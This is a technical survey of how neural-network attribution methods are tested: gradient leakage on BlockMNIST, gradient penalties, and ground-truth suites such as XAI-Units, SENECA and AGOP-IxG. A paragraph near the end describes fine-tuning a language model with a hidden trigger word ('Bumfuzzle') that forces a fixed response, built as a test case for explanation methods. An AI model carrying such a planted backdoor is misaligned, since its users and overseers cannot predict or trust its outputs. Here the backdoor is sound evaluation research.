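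Gradients and LIME both exposed the problem. In one example, where the network mistook a 7 for a 3, both methods highlighted the grey square. LIME also showed that the main body of the digit mattered, while the gradients showed where adding strokes would turn the digit into another one. Penalising the gradients at the squares restored test accuracy to its level on the ordinary digits. This recovery confirms, without relying on gradients, that the network had switched from using the squares to using the digits.

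Iris-Cancer is a table of 100 examples with 34 features. Ross and colleagues joined the four measurements of an iris flower to the features of a breast tumour, pairing one species with each tumour class, so either group of features can predict the label. Average accuracy over 350 random splits was 92%, and it fell to 81% when the researchers removed the iris features from the test examples.

The gradients were large for the iris features, but LIME found only one important feature, from the tumour data. Changing how LIME perturbed the input did not help. Ross and colleagues suggest that LIME works best when it can hide a few meaningful chunks of an input, which is difficult with continuous measurements. After they penalised the iris gradients, accuracy was almost the same with and without the iris features.

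Gradients were also much faster than LIME. An explanation for Iris-Cancer took 0.000019 seconds with gradients and 0.03 seconds with LIME, and the difference was even larger for the Toy Color images. This speed makes it practical to recalculate gradient explanations throughout training.

### BlockMNIST

A later test was much less favourable to gradients. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) examined the common assumption that features with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Each of its BlockMNIST images consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square pattern of lines in every image.

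The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Setting every pixel in the null block to zero changed almost no predictions, so the block seemed to have no influence. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks, in a simple fully connected network and in ResNet18, a widely used image network. The results were similar for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their signal. To test this, they trained networks on images with the digit always at the top. The gradients highlighted the digit and not the null block. These networks had learned to use only the top, since their accuracy fell to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom.

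The researchers also tested whether the stray gradients were left over from the random initial weights. On four ordinary image datasets, gradients were at least ten times as large after training as before, and the two sets of gradients were uncorrelated, which makes this explanation unlikely.

Changing the attribution method did not help either. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation (which discards negative values on the way back through the network) and occlusion (which covers patches of the image) also highlighted the null block. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also found substantial leakage in a highly accurate BlockMNIST network. It markedly reduced the leakage by changing the network instead of the explanation, using a single cleaned image.

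Shah and colleagues also used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes chosen to cause errors, so that it resists such changes. In the networks trained this way, by contrast, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues found a similar contrast on ordinary images by keeping some of the pixels, blanking the rest and training new networks on the result. For ResNets on two photograph datasets, when less than 40% of the pixels were kept, those with the largest gradients were *less* useful for classification than those with the smallest. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. This test assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original ones, so Shah and colleagues also needed images with a known answer.

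### Leakage in a network with ten inputs

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Its smallest form has inputs of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1) and the other nine are zero, so the last five never carry a signal.

Their theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinite width. If gradient descent converges there, it converges to a classifier with the largest possible margin, meaning that its least certain correct answer is as certain as possible. The theorem shows that one such classifier has equally large gradients for all the positions that can hold the signal and zero gradients for the rest. From the proof, its score for the ten-number problem is, up to a constant factor,

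f(x) = max(0, 1 + S) − max(0, 1 − S), where S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

The network adds the first five numbers, so its gradient gives all five equal weight, regardless of which one holds the signal. In an experiment, a network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

For adversarial training, Shah and colleagues have a conjecture instead of a theorem. They expect a score proportional to

g(x) = Σᵢ [max(0, 3xᵢ − 1) − max(0, −3xᵢ − 1)], for i = 1 to 5

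Each position now has a threshold, and numbers between −1/3 and 1/3 have no effect. The table compares the two scores for an input with x₃ = 1 and zeros elsewhere.

| | Sum, f | Thresholds, g |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 2 |
| Positions with a nonzero gradient | x₁ to x₅ | x₃ only |
| Score after x₁ changes to −0.3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Score after x₁ changes to −1 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas show why adversarial training would favour thresholds. If an attacker can move every number by 0.35, S can fall from 1 to −0.75, which gives the wrong label. The same attack lowers g only from 2 to 0.75, so the label stays correct. In the experiment, a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.35 did have gradients concentrated on the signal.

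The gradient is correct for both functions, since a small change to x₁ affects f but not g. The cleaner gradient of g means only that small changes at the other positions do not affect its output. The last row shows that a full-sized signal of −1 at x₁ would cancel the original signal in either network, so g still depends on those positions.

For f, input times gradient would highlight only x₃, because the other inputs are zero. Multiplying by the input can't be expected to work as a remedy on BlockMNIST, because the lines in the null block have nonzero pixel values.

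### Why the tests gave different results

The outcomes most likely differ because the Toy Color rules always concern the same pixels, while the BlockMNIST digit moves. Fixing the digit at the top, with no other change to the images, eliminated the leakage, which supports this inference.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) suggests how ordinary training might cause the leakage. It analyses data in which each class consists of several clusters, and proves that gradient descent leads a two-layer ReLU network to use the average of each class's cluster centres, although a more robust solution exists. In BlockMNIST, each class has one cluster of images with the digit at the top and another with the digit at the bottom. A network that used the average of the two centres would respond to digit-like strokes in both halves. The proof does not cover BlockMNIST, so this connection is also an inference.

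The grey square in Decoy MNIST moves between four corners, and Ross and colleagues still judged the gradients useful, so the position of the signal can't be the whole explanation. They checked whether the gradients revealed the square but didn't measure how much of the gradient fell in the other three corners. They also saw it as an advantage that gradients show where new strokes would change a digit. Shah and colleagues treated much the same behaviour as an error, because a user might conclude that the lines in the null block influenced the prediction. They acknowledged that, in hindsight, it seemed natural for a gradient to respond to possible changes in the null block.

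The two tests therefore used different standards. A gradient can correctly reveal which kinds of pixels a network responds to across the dataset without showing which pixels produced its answer for one image. Setting the null block to zero tests whether the lines already there matter, but the gradient also reflects how the output would change if part of a digit appeared there.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) proposes a theory that may explain why gradients are cleaner after adversarial training. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. If a network's output changes less when an image moves out of this part than when it moves within it, the network's gradients lie approximately along the directions in which realistic images vary. Adding a faint stroke to the null block would move an image out of this part,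 so such a network should have little gradient there.

Adversarial training may not always remove leakage. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) uses integrated gradients and reports leakage on BlockMNIST in an adversarially trained network. That network was trained on single-step attacks, while Shah and colleagues used stronger, multi-step attacks, which could explain the different results.

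### Better pictures without better behaviour

Gradient penalties performed less well in a recent test with several kinds of planted clue. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the clothing. They planted one of three clues to the class: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The clue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In one test set, the clue was random and matched the class in only 10% of images.

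The study compared two ways of using a mask that marks the clothing. The first penalises the explanation, either for gradients outside the clothing or for a poor match between the gradient map and the mask. The second also trains the network on images that show only the clothing against a uniform background.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured the network's behaviour separately from its explanations. They tested its accuracy with random clues and showed it images that contained only the clothing or only the clue. The results below are the largest average improvements they report for each approach.

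| Approach | Accuracy with random clues | Share of attribution on the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising the explanation | +1.6 points | +14 points |
| Training on the clothing alone | +4.8 points | smaller gains |

Penalties on the explanation mainly improved the explanation itself. The improvement carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are closely related to the penalised gradient, but less reliably to occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Training on images masked to show only the clothing changed the networks' behaviour more, especially for the coloured square and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing, where the mask can't remove it.

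These results seem to conflict with Decoy MNIST, where a gradient penalty restored full accuracy. The different penalties may partly explain this. Ross and colleagues penalised the size of the gradient at the misleading square, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues penalised the share of the gradient outside the clothing. If the gradient has a size of 1 at both the clue and the clothing, and then grows to 9 at the clothing, the clue's share falls from 50% to 10%, although the network is as sensitive to the clue as before. The networks, images and penalty strengths also differed, so the penalties are only a possible explanation.

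Even a penalty on size has a loophole. Let a clue s take only the values −1 and 1, and let the score be

max(0, s + ½) − max(0, s − ½) − ½

The score is −½ for one value and ½ for the other, so it depends entirely on the clue. But the score is flat at both values, so the gradient and the penalty are zero. This is the saturation problem again, and a network could in principle avoid the penalty while still using the clue.

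Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether each explanation still described its network. They replaced pixels in order of importance, then in the reverse order, and compared how soon the predicted label changed. In one case, they combined all their training methods on a training set where the coloured square matched the class in 95% of images. The network became more accurate with random clues and relied more on the clothing, and its explanations also moved towards the clothing. Yet these explanations did worse on the pixel test than those of the original network. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had moved further towards the clothing than the network had. The original explanations could score well because they highlighted the coloured square that the original network was using.

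## Test suites with known correct answers

Several research groups have built suites of small tests that automatically score attribution methods against a correct answer for every input. The suites differ in whether that answer comes from the network being explained or from the rule that generated the data.

### One behaviour per network

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built most of their tests around small ReLU networks whose weights they set by hand. They chose the weights so that each network shows one kind of behaviour, and paired each network with synthetic data. The idea comes from unit tests in software engineering, which check one function of a program at a time.

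For most tests, the correct answer comes from ablation, which means setting a feature to a baseline value, usually zero, and recording how much the output M changes:

answer for feature i = M(x) − M(x with xᵢ = 0)

The score is the mean squared difference between the explanation and the correct answer, so lower is better. Most networks had ten input features, and Lee and colleagues used 1,000 test inputs in each of five trials. The table gives errors for the hand-built networks.

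| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zeros | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
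| LIME (linear regression) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

The comparison omits the plain gradient, which would have failed even the easiest test. For the weighted sum 2x₁ − x₂ at (3, 1), setting each feature to zero in turn gives the correct answer, (6, −1), and input times gradient gives the same. The plain gradient is (2, −1), an error of 8 on the suite's measure, because the suite tests each feature's contribution relative to zero, not the output's sensitivity to that feature.

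### Conflicts and interactions

In the conflict test, each continuous feature is paired with another feature that can cancel its effect. Lee and colleagues compare this to a patient whose normal temperature would usually suggest a low risk of death, but who has just taken a fever-reducing drug.

A network with one unit reproduces the problem. Let x be positive and at most 1, let c be 0 or 1, and let

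f(x, c) = max(0, x − 10c)

At (0.8, 1), the unit is off and the output is 0. The suite's answer is 0.8 for x and −0.8 for c, since x would have produced 0.8 and c removed it. But the gradient and input times gradient are both zero. Integrated gradients also gives zero, because x and c grow together along the straight line from (0, 0), which keeps the unit off. This is probably why the three gradient-based methods tied at 0.175. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the inputs. Adding x first gives (0.8, −0.8) and adding c first gives (0, 0), so the average is (0.4, −0.4). Its squared error in this example is a quarter of the gradient methods' error, and in the suite it was about a third.

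However, the suite's answer depends on the order of ablation. Lee and colleagues remove c first and then x. If we remove x first and then c, the output stays at 0 after both removals, so the answer would be (0, 0). The gradient-based methods would then be exactly right and the Shapley value would be wrong. The chosen order makes sense for a test meant to reveal conflicts, but the network alone does not determine it.

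The interaction test uses the opposite order. A categorical feature c sets the weight of a continuous feature x, just as whether a client is young or old might determine how much their salary affects their credit score. Suppose the weight is 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1. At x = 1 and c = 1, the output is 3. Removing x first gives x all 3 units and c nothing, which is the suite's answer. Removing c first, as in the conflict test, would give c 2 units and x only 1. The Shapley value is halfway between the two, with 2 units for x and 1 for c. The gradient-based methods' perfect score on this test and the Shapley method's worse score therefore depend partly on the suite's choice of order, which could have been reversed.

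### Meaningful zeros

A value of zero can be important, as with a heart rate of zero. The test for this has features that are either 0 or 1, and the network's output changes when one of them is 0. A simplified version for one feature is

f(x) = x + 5 max(0, 1 − x)

The output is 5 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the ablation answer at x = 1 is −4. Input times gradient gives 1, which has the wrong sign, because the ReLU unit is off just above x = 1 and the slope there is 1. Integrated gradients give the correct answer because they use the slope of −4 between 0 and 1. This is another case of saturation, and it explains how input times gradient could have an error of 11.899 where integrated gradients had none.

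Lee and colleagues write that an attribution method should ideally give a nonzero value to a meaningful zero, but their formula for the correct answer gives it zero, because setting a feature to 0 changes nothing if it is already 0. The methods with perfect scores would therefore also give zero importance to the stopped heart. The test checks whether a method captures the effect of changing a feature from 1 to 0, but not whether it can explain a prediction that depends on a feature being 0.

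### AND and OR

The Boolean tests represent True as 1 and False as −1. Zero isn't a valid value, so Lee and colleagues identify which features would have to change to reverse the output and divide the change in output equally among them. For an OR of ten features with four True, all four would have to become False. The output would fall by 2, from 1 to −1, so each of the four gets 2/4 = 0.5 and the rest get 0.

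The AND network can be as simple as

2 max(0, b₁ + … + b₁₀ − 9) − 1

The classifier outputs 1 if all ten features are True and −1 otherwise. Its gradient is zero for every input except the one where all the features are True, so input times gradient almost always gives zeros. If all 1,024 combinations are equally common, the mean squared error is 0.095, close to the 0.094 in the suite.

Swapping True and False in the inputs and the output turns AND into OR and vice versa, and the correct answers swap in the same way. The Shapley, KernelSHAP and LIME errors are therefore almost identical for the two tests. But the error of input times gradient was 35 times as large for OR as for AND, and 36 times as large as the error from assigning zero to everything. The cause must be the slope of the OR network at its inputs. A Boolean rule specifies the output only at the corners of a cube, so whoever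 builds the network can choose how the output varies in between, and input times gradient depends on that choice as well as on the rule.

### Shattered gradients

Another test uses inputs where a tiny change greatly alters the explanation. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with max(0, x − 100). When x rises from 99.99 to 100.01, the output rises from 0 to 0.01, but input times gradient jumps from 0 to 100.01.

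This test has no correct answers, so it measures stability with the max-sensitivity score that Yeh and colleagues used. On the hand-built network, the three gradient-based methods scored 1.896 and Shapley value sampling scored 0.825. The lower score means that the Shapley explanations were more stable, but not that they were more accurate.

The gradient-based methods score equally, which suggests that the suite's network differs from the one in the illustration, where integrated gradients would rise only from 0 to 0.01. The scores would be equal in a ReLU network without bias terms, because its gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input.

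### A fault in a DeepLIFT implementation

One test evaluates explanations of class probabilities. Some of its features, which Lee and colleagues call common features, add the same amount to every class score and so cannot affect the softmax probabilities. A correct explanation assigns them zero attribution, so the test's error is the mean squared attribution they receive.

Every method had zero error on the hand-built network except DeepLIFT, whose error averaged 62.9 with a standard deviation of 80.5 across the trials. The researchers used the version in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods, and compared it with the original DeepLIFT paper.

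That paper recommends explaining the class scores instead of the softmax outputs, and then normalising the contributions. Normalisation subtracts a feature's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to the class of interest. For example, if a common feature contributes 2 to each of three class scores, its average is 2 and its normalised contribution is 0. A feature that contributes 3 to the first class and nothing to the others has an average of 1, so its normalised contribution to the first class is 3 − 1 = 2.

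Captum did the reverse: it normalised when the user explained softmax outputs and left out the step when the user explained class scores.

| What DeepLIFT explained | Error on common features |
|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, normalised (Captum's default) | 62.9 |
| Class scores, not normalised | 0.991 |
| Class scores, normalised (as the paper recommends) | 0.000 |

On networks that Lee and colleagues trained on the same data, the faulty version had an error of 0.002, among the lowest of all the methods. Anyone testing only on trained networks would have had no reason to look for a fault.

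### Taking the answer from the data generator

Other suites derive the correct explanation from the function that produced the labels. *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2020) introduced SENECA, which generates classifiers whose correct explanations are known by design. The version for feature importance starts with a randomly generated function. The correct explanation for an input is the derivative of that function at the point on the decision boundary nearest the input.

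This procedure can give a very different result from the explanation vector for the seedling score x₁x₂, whose boundary consists of the two axes. For the seedling at (1.1, 1), the nearest boundary point is (1.1, 0), where the derivative is (0, 1.1), so only water matters. The gradient at the seedling is (1, 1.1), which gives both features nearly equal weight. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.74, even though both are correct derivatives of the same function. For a similar seedling at (1, 1.1), the nearest boundary point is on the other axis, so SENECA's result switches to temperature alone, while the explanation vector barely changes.

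An implementation can add further arbitrary choices. The software library teex's *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations* demonstrates SENECA with 100 observations and four features. It scales each feature's importance to the range from −1 to 1 across whatever observations the user explains together. The "correct" explanation of the first observation in the demonstration changes accordingly:

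| Observations explained together | Correct explanation of the first one |
|---|---|
| The first alone | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| The first ten | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| All 100 | (1, 1, 0.19, −0.30) |

The classifier and the observation are the same in each row, but the answer for the last feature changes from fully positive to fully negative and then to weakly negative. An attribution method could match at most one of these answers.

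The data generator in OpenXAI, a 2022 benchmark toolkit, draws clusters of points from normal distributions and gives each cluster a random mask that determines which features can affect the label there. All the points in a cluster share the same correct answer. According to Lee and colleagues, OpenXAI's creators proved that these answers hold for the most accurate possible model, but a trained network may be less accurate than that.

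### The blame problem

When an explanation differs from the generator's answer, either the explanation is wrong about the network or the network has not learned the generator's rule. Amir Hossein Akhavan Rahnama, who wrote *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it*, gave this ambiguity its name because evaluators may blame the explanation for the network's error.

The problem exists even for a linear model with perfect accuracy. In the example of the two thermometers that always agree, suppose the generator labels each seedling by the sign of the first reading, so the correct explanation is (1, 0). Models with weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) predict equally well, but only the first has a gradient that points in the same direction as (1, 0).

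| Weights | Score at (0.5, 0.5) | Gradient of the score | Cosine with the generator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | (0, 2) | 0 |

The gradient describes each model exactly, yet its grade ranges from perfect to the worst possible for a vector with no negative components. A fake method that always returned (1, 0), whatever the model, would get a perfect grade for all three. The usual penalty on the sum of squared weights would lead training to (1, 1), because that sum is 2 there and 4 for the other two models. Training is therefore most likely to produce a model whose correct explanation doesn't match the generator's.

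DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, accepts correct answers derived from a dataset as a test of whether explanations are faithful to the model only if the data encode exactly one possible rationale. The thermometer data do not meet this condition.

Rahnama found visible disagreements between the correct answers and the decision boundaries in plots of two-feature networks. In one network trained on OpenXAI's clusters, the correct answer for the top left cluster gave no importance to the horizontal feature, but the nearest decision boundary used that feature to separate the classes. The two can disagree because the correct answer is a mask that describes a single cluster, while the network also has to separate that cluster from its neighbours.

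Some generators don't supply a separate answer for each input. In "orange skin", one of the synthetic problems Jianbo Chen and colleagues published in 2018, the label depends on the sum of the squares of four features. Rahnama objects that the same four features count as important at every input. At (2, 0, 0, 0), the derivative of the sum is (4, 0, 0, 0), so only the first feature matters for small changes. A gradient that correctly identified only the first feature would seem to have missed the other three.

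Another comparison used noisy labels generated from 2x₀ − x₁. SENECA gave (1, −1) as the correct explanation for all 1,000 inputs, although the function's gradient is (2, −1). teex scales each feature separately, which would explain the missing factor of 2. An explanation that matched the gradient exactly would have a cosine similarity of only 0.95 with SENECA's answer.

Rahnama avoids the blame problem by explaining models simple enough that the correct attributions can be read from their formulas. In logistic regression, for instance, the log-odds are a sum of terms wⱼxⱼ, and these terms can serve as the correct attributions. This choice favours input times gradient, which equals wⱼxⱼ by definition. Rahnama rejects using the weights alone because they are the same for every input. That objection assumes we want each feature's contribution. If we want the local slope, the weights are correct,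 because a linear score has the same slope everywhere.

SENECA can also avoid the blame problem if we explain the generated classifier directly instead of training another model on its labels. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *Explanations Go Linear*, with 4 to 64 features. For each number of features, they generated five linear and five rule-based classifiers and explained 2,048 inputs per classifier. This works for methods that need only the model's outputs, but a classifier made of if-then rules has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it can't usefully test explanation vectors.

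### Twenty features and a gradient filter

The benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) shows how much the generator's answers can affect a comparison. It uses three generated classification tasks, each with 20 features and three classes, and trains a network with four hidden layers on each task. Each class has a true score, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding noise. Only the first five or six features affect the scores.

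In the linear task, the correct answer for a feature is its weight in the class score multiplied by its distance from the mean. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam estimated the slope of the true score by finite differences, moving each feature by 0.0001 in both directions, and then multiplied the slope by the feature's value. For example, if a class score is x₂x₃ + x₄, the slopes at x₂ = 2, x₃ = 0.5 and x₄ = 1 are 0.5, 2 and 1, but multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives 1 for all three. The benchmark therefore tests contributions rather than sensitivity, and like XAI-Units it leaves out the plain gradient.

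Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, filters the gradient before multiplying it by the input. It averages the products gⱼgₖ of the gradient components over the training data to get a matrix M. It then removes from M the directions in which gradients are usually weak, and multiplies the gradient at the input by the result. Results are averages over four runs. "Noise" is the share of attribution given to irrelevant features.

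| Method | Linear: rank correlation | Linear: noise | Sparse nonlinear: rank correlation | Sparse nonlinear: noise | Interaction: rank correlation | Interaction: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.066 | 0.516 | 0.244 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.409 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.245 | 0.403 | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| Input times gradient | 0.521 | 0.299 | 0.400 | 0.461 | 0.431 | 0.536 |
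| LIME | 0.696 | 0.172 | 0.358 | 0.619 | 0.230 | 0.629 |

AGOP-IxG did best on both measures in every task and took at most 0.1 seconds per dataset, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP. The low rank correlations exaggerate the errors. In the linear task, the correct attribution is exactly zero for 15 features, so those features tie. A method that ranks the five informative features perfectly but gives the others tiny unequal values can reach a rank correlation of only 0.76, so 0.707 is close to the practical maximum.

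The blame problem also affects the noise measure. The networks classified every training example correctly, including those whose labels the noise had changed. To fit these examples, a network probably has to use irrelevant features, and a faithful explanation would then give those features some importance. Katakam evaluates only correctly classified test inputs because the network may use different features when it makes a mistake. But a correct prediction doesn't guarantee that the network used the right features.

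Explanations of a network that learned the linear task perfectly could still differ from the answers, because the label depends only on differences between class scores. A feature with a weight of 1.5 in all three scores cannot affect the label, but Katakam's formula would count it as important. In one run, the filter kept two directions on this task. This is consistent with the network having learned the two independent differences among the three scores rather than the scores themselves.

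The design may also favour the filter. Suppose a model's gradient is (1, 0) at 90% of inputs and (0, 1) at nearly all the rest. M is then approximately diagonal, with entries 0.9 and 0.1. At a rare input where the gradient is (1, 1), the filter would change it to about (0.9, 0.1) and hide a feature that matters there. This seldom lowers the filter's score on Katakam's tasks, because the same 14 or 15 features are irrelevant at every input, so information about the whole dataset helps. On two real datasets, where Katakam removed the highest-ranked features and retrained the network, the five methods were almost tied, and AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset.

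### Asking the trained network

When an explanation looks wrong, the fault may lie with the explanation or with the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this ambiguity without building networks by hand. They train a network, change one part of an input and record how the network's output changes. That record is the correct answer for that change, even if the network has learned the wrong rule.

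Their tabular task has three features between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. The label is positive if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The correct importance of a feature is the change in the network's output when the feature falls by one step. The new input is always valid, and no baseline is needed. The paper describes its subject as model-agnostic methods, which need only a model's outputs, but it also tests the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The similarity score in the table is the overlap between the explanation and the correct answer, where 1 is perfect.

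| Method | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute values) | 0.980 |
| LORE (based on decision rules) | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

The plain gradient is almost guaranteed a near-perfect score because the correct answer is itself an estimate of the gradient. The change in output over a step of 0.01 is roughly 0.01 times the slope. The score shows that the step is small enough for the slope to predict its effect, but not that gradients are better explanations in general.

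For the seedling at (2, 0.5), the size of the step determines which method scores higher, even though the model and the explanations stay the same. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the score x₁x₂ by 0.005, and lowering x₂ by 0.01 reduces it by 0.02, so the correct shares of importance are 20% and 80%. The gradient gives the same shares and has a similarity of 1, while integrated gradients give 50% each and have a similarity of 0.7. If we instead set each feature to zero in turn, as in XAI-Units, the score falls by 1 in both cases. The correct shares are then 50% each, so integrated gradients have a similarity of 1 and the gradient has 0.7.

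Miró-Nicolau and colleagues made much larger changes in their image experiment. They turned artificial pictures of birds into black-and-white silhouettes and removed whole parts, such as the beak or a wing. The training data included birds with missing parts, so the network was already familiar with such images. The gradient's similarity was only 0.378. On a second measure, which tests whether relevant pixels rank above randomly chosen ones, it scored 0.500, the same as chance. LIME had the lowest similarity, 0.293, but the highest score on the second measure, 0.932. It was helped there by a procedure that first separates the bird from the background.

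### Hand-built or trained?

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks, with three hidden layers of 100 units, on the data from their tests. The table compares the errors of two methods on both types of network, except in the row for shattered gradients, which gives max-sensitivity.

| Test | Input times gradient, hand-built | Input times gradient, trained | Integrated gradients, hand-built | Integrated gradients, trained |
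|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Conflict | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Interaction | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Meaningful zeros | 11.899 | 0.953 | 0.000 | 0.345 |
| AND | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| OR | 3.287 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Shattered gradients | 1.896 | 96.579 | 1.896 | 17.943 |

Some of the worst failures of input times gradient nearly disappeared in trained networks. Its errors on AND and OR became equal, which supports the view that the hand-built network's wiring caused the failure on OR. In the conflict test on trained networks, integrated gradients did slightly better than Shapley value sampling, which had an error of 0.068. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads a conflict over many units, so some stay on and pass a gradient back. Gradients, however, were far less stable after training, so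 a hand-built network can also make a method look better than it would be in practice.

The errors on trained networks are harder to interpret because the correct answers still come from the original rule. On the conflict data, the trained networks' predictions had a mean squared error of 0.160, so they had not learned the rule exactly. Part of each attribution error could arise because the method correctly describes what the network learned, which differs from the rule. Hand-built networks remove this doubt, so they are better for checking whether software computes what its designers intended. They provide less evidence about how often a method fails on networks that people use.

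Researchers can also create a known answer in a much larger trained model by planting a behaviour in it. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained the rare word "Bumfuzzle". A good explanation of that response should point to the trigger word. In the version they tuned most strongly, removing each word in turn identified the trigger with a perfect 1.000, and Shapley value sampling scored 0.669. Integrated gradients scored 0.040, perhaps because the straight line between two words passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

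The approach of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues could separate the two sources of error in the tabular tests. An experimenter could ablate the features of each trained network and use the network's own outputs as the correct answers, which would take about one extra evaluation per feature. An explanation that matched these answers but not the original rule would correctly describe a network that had learned something other than that rule. The experimenter would still have to decide whether to change each feature slightly or remove it entirely and, if features interact, in what order to remove them.
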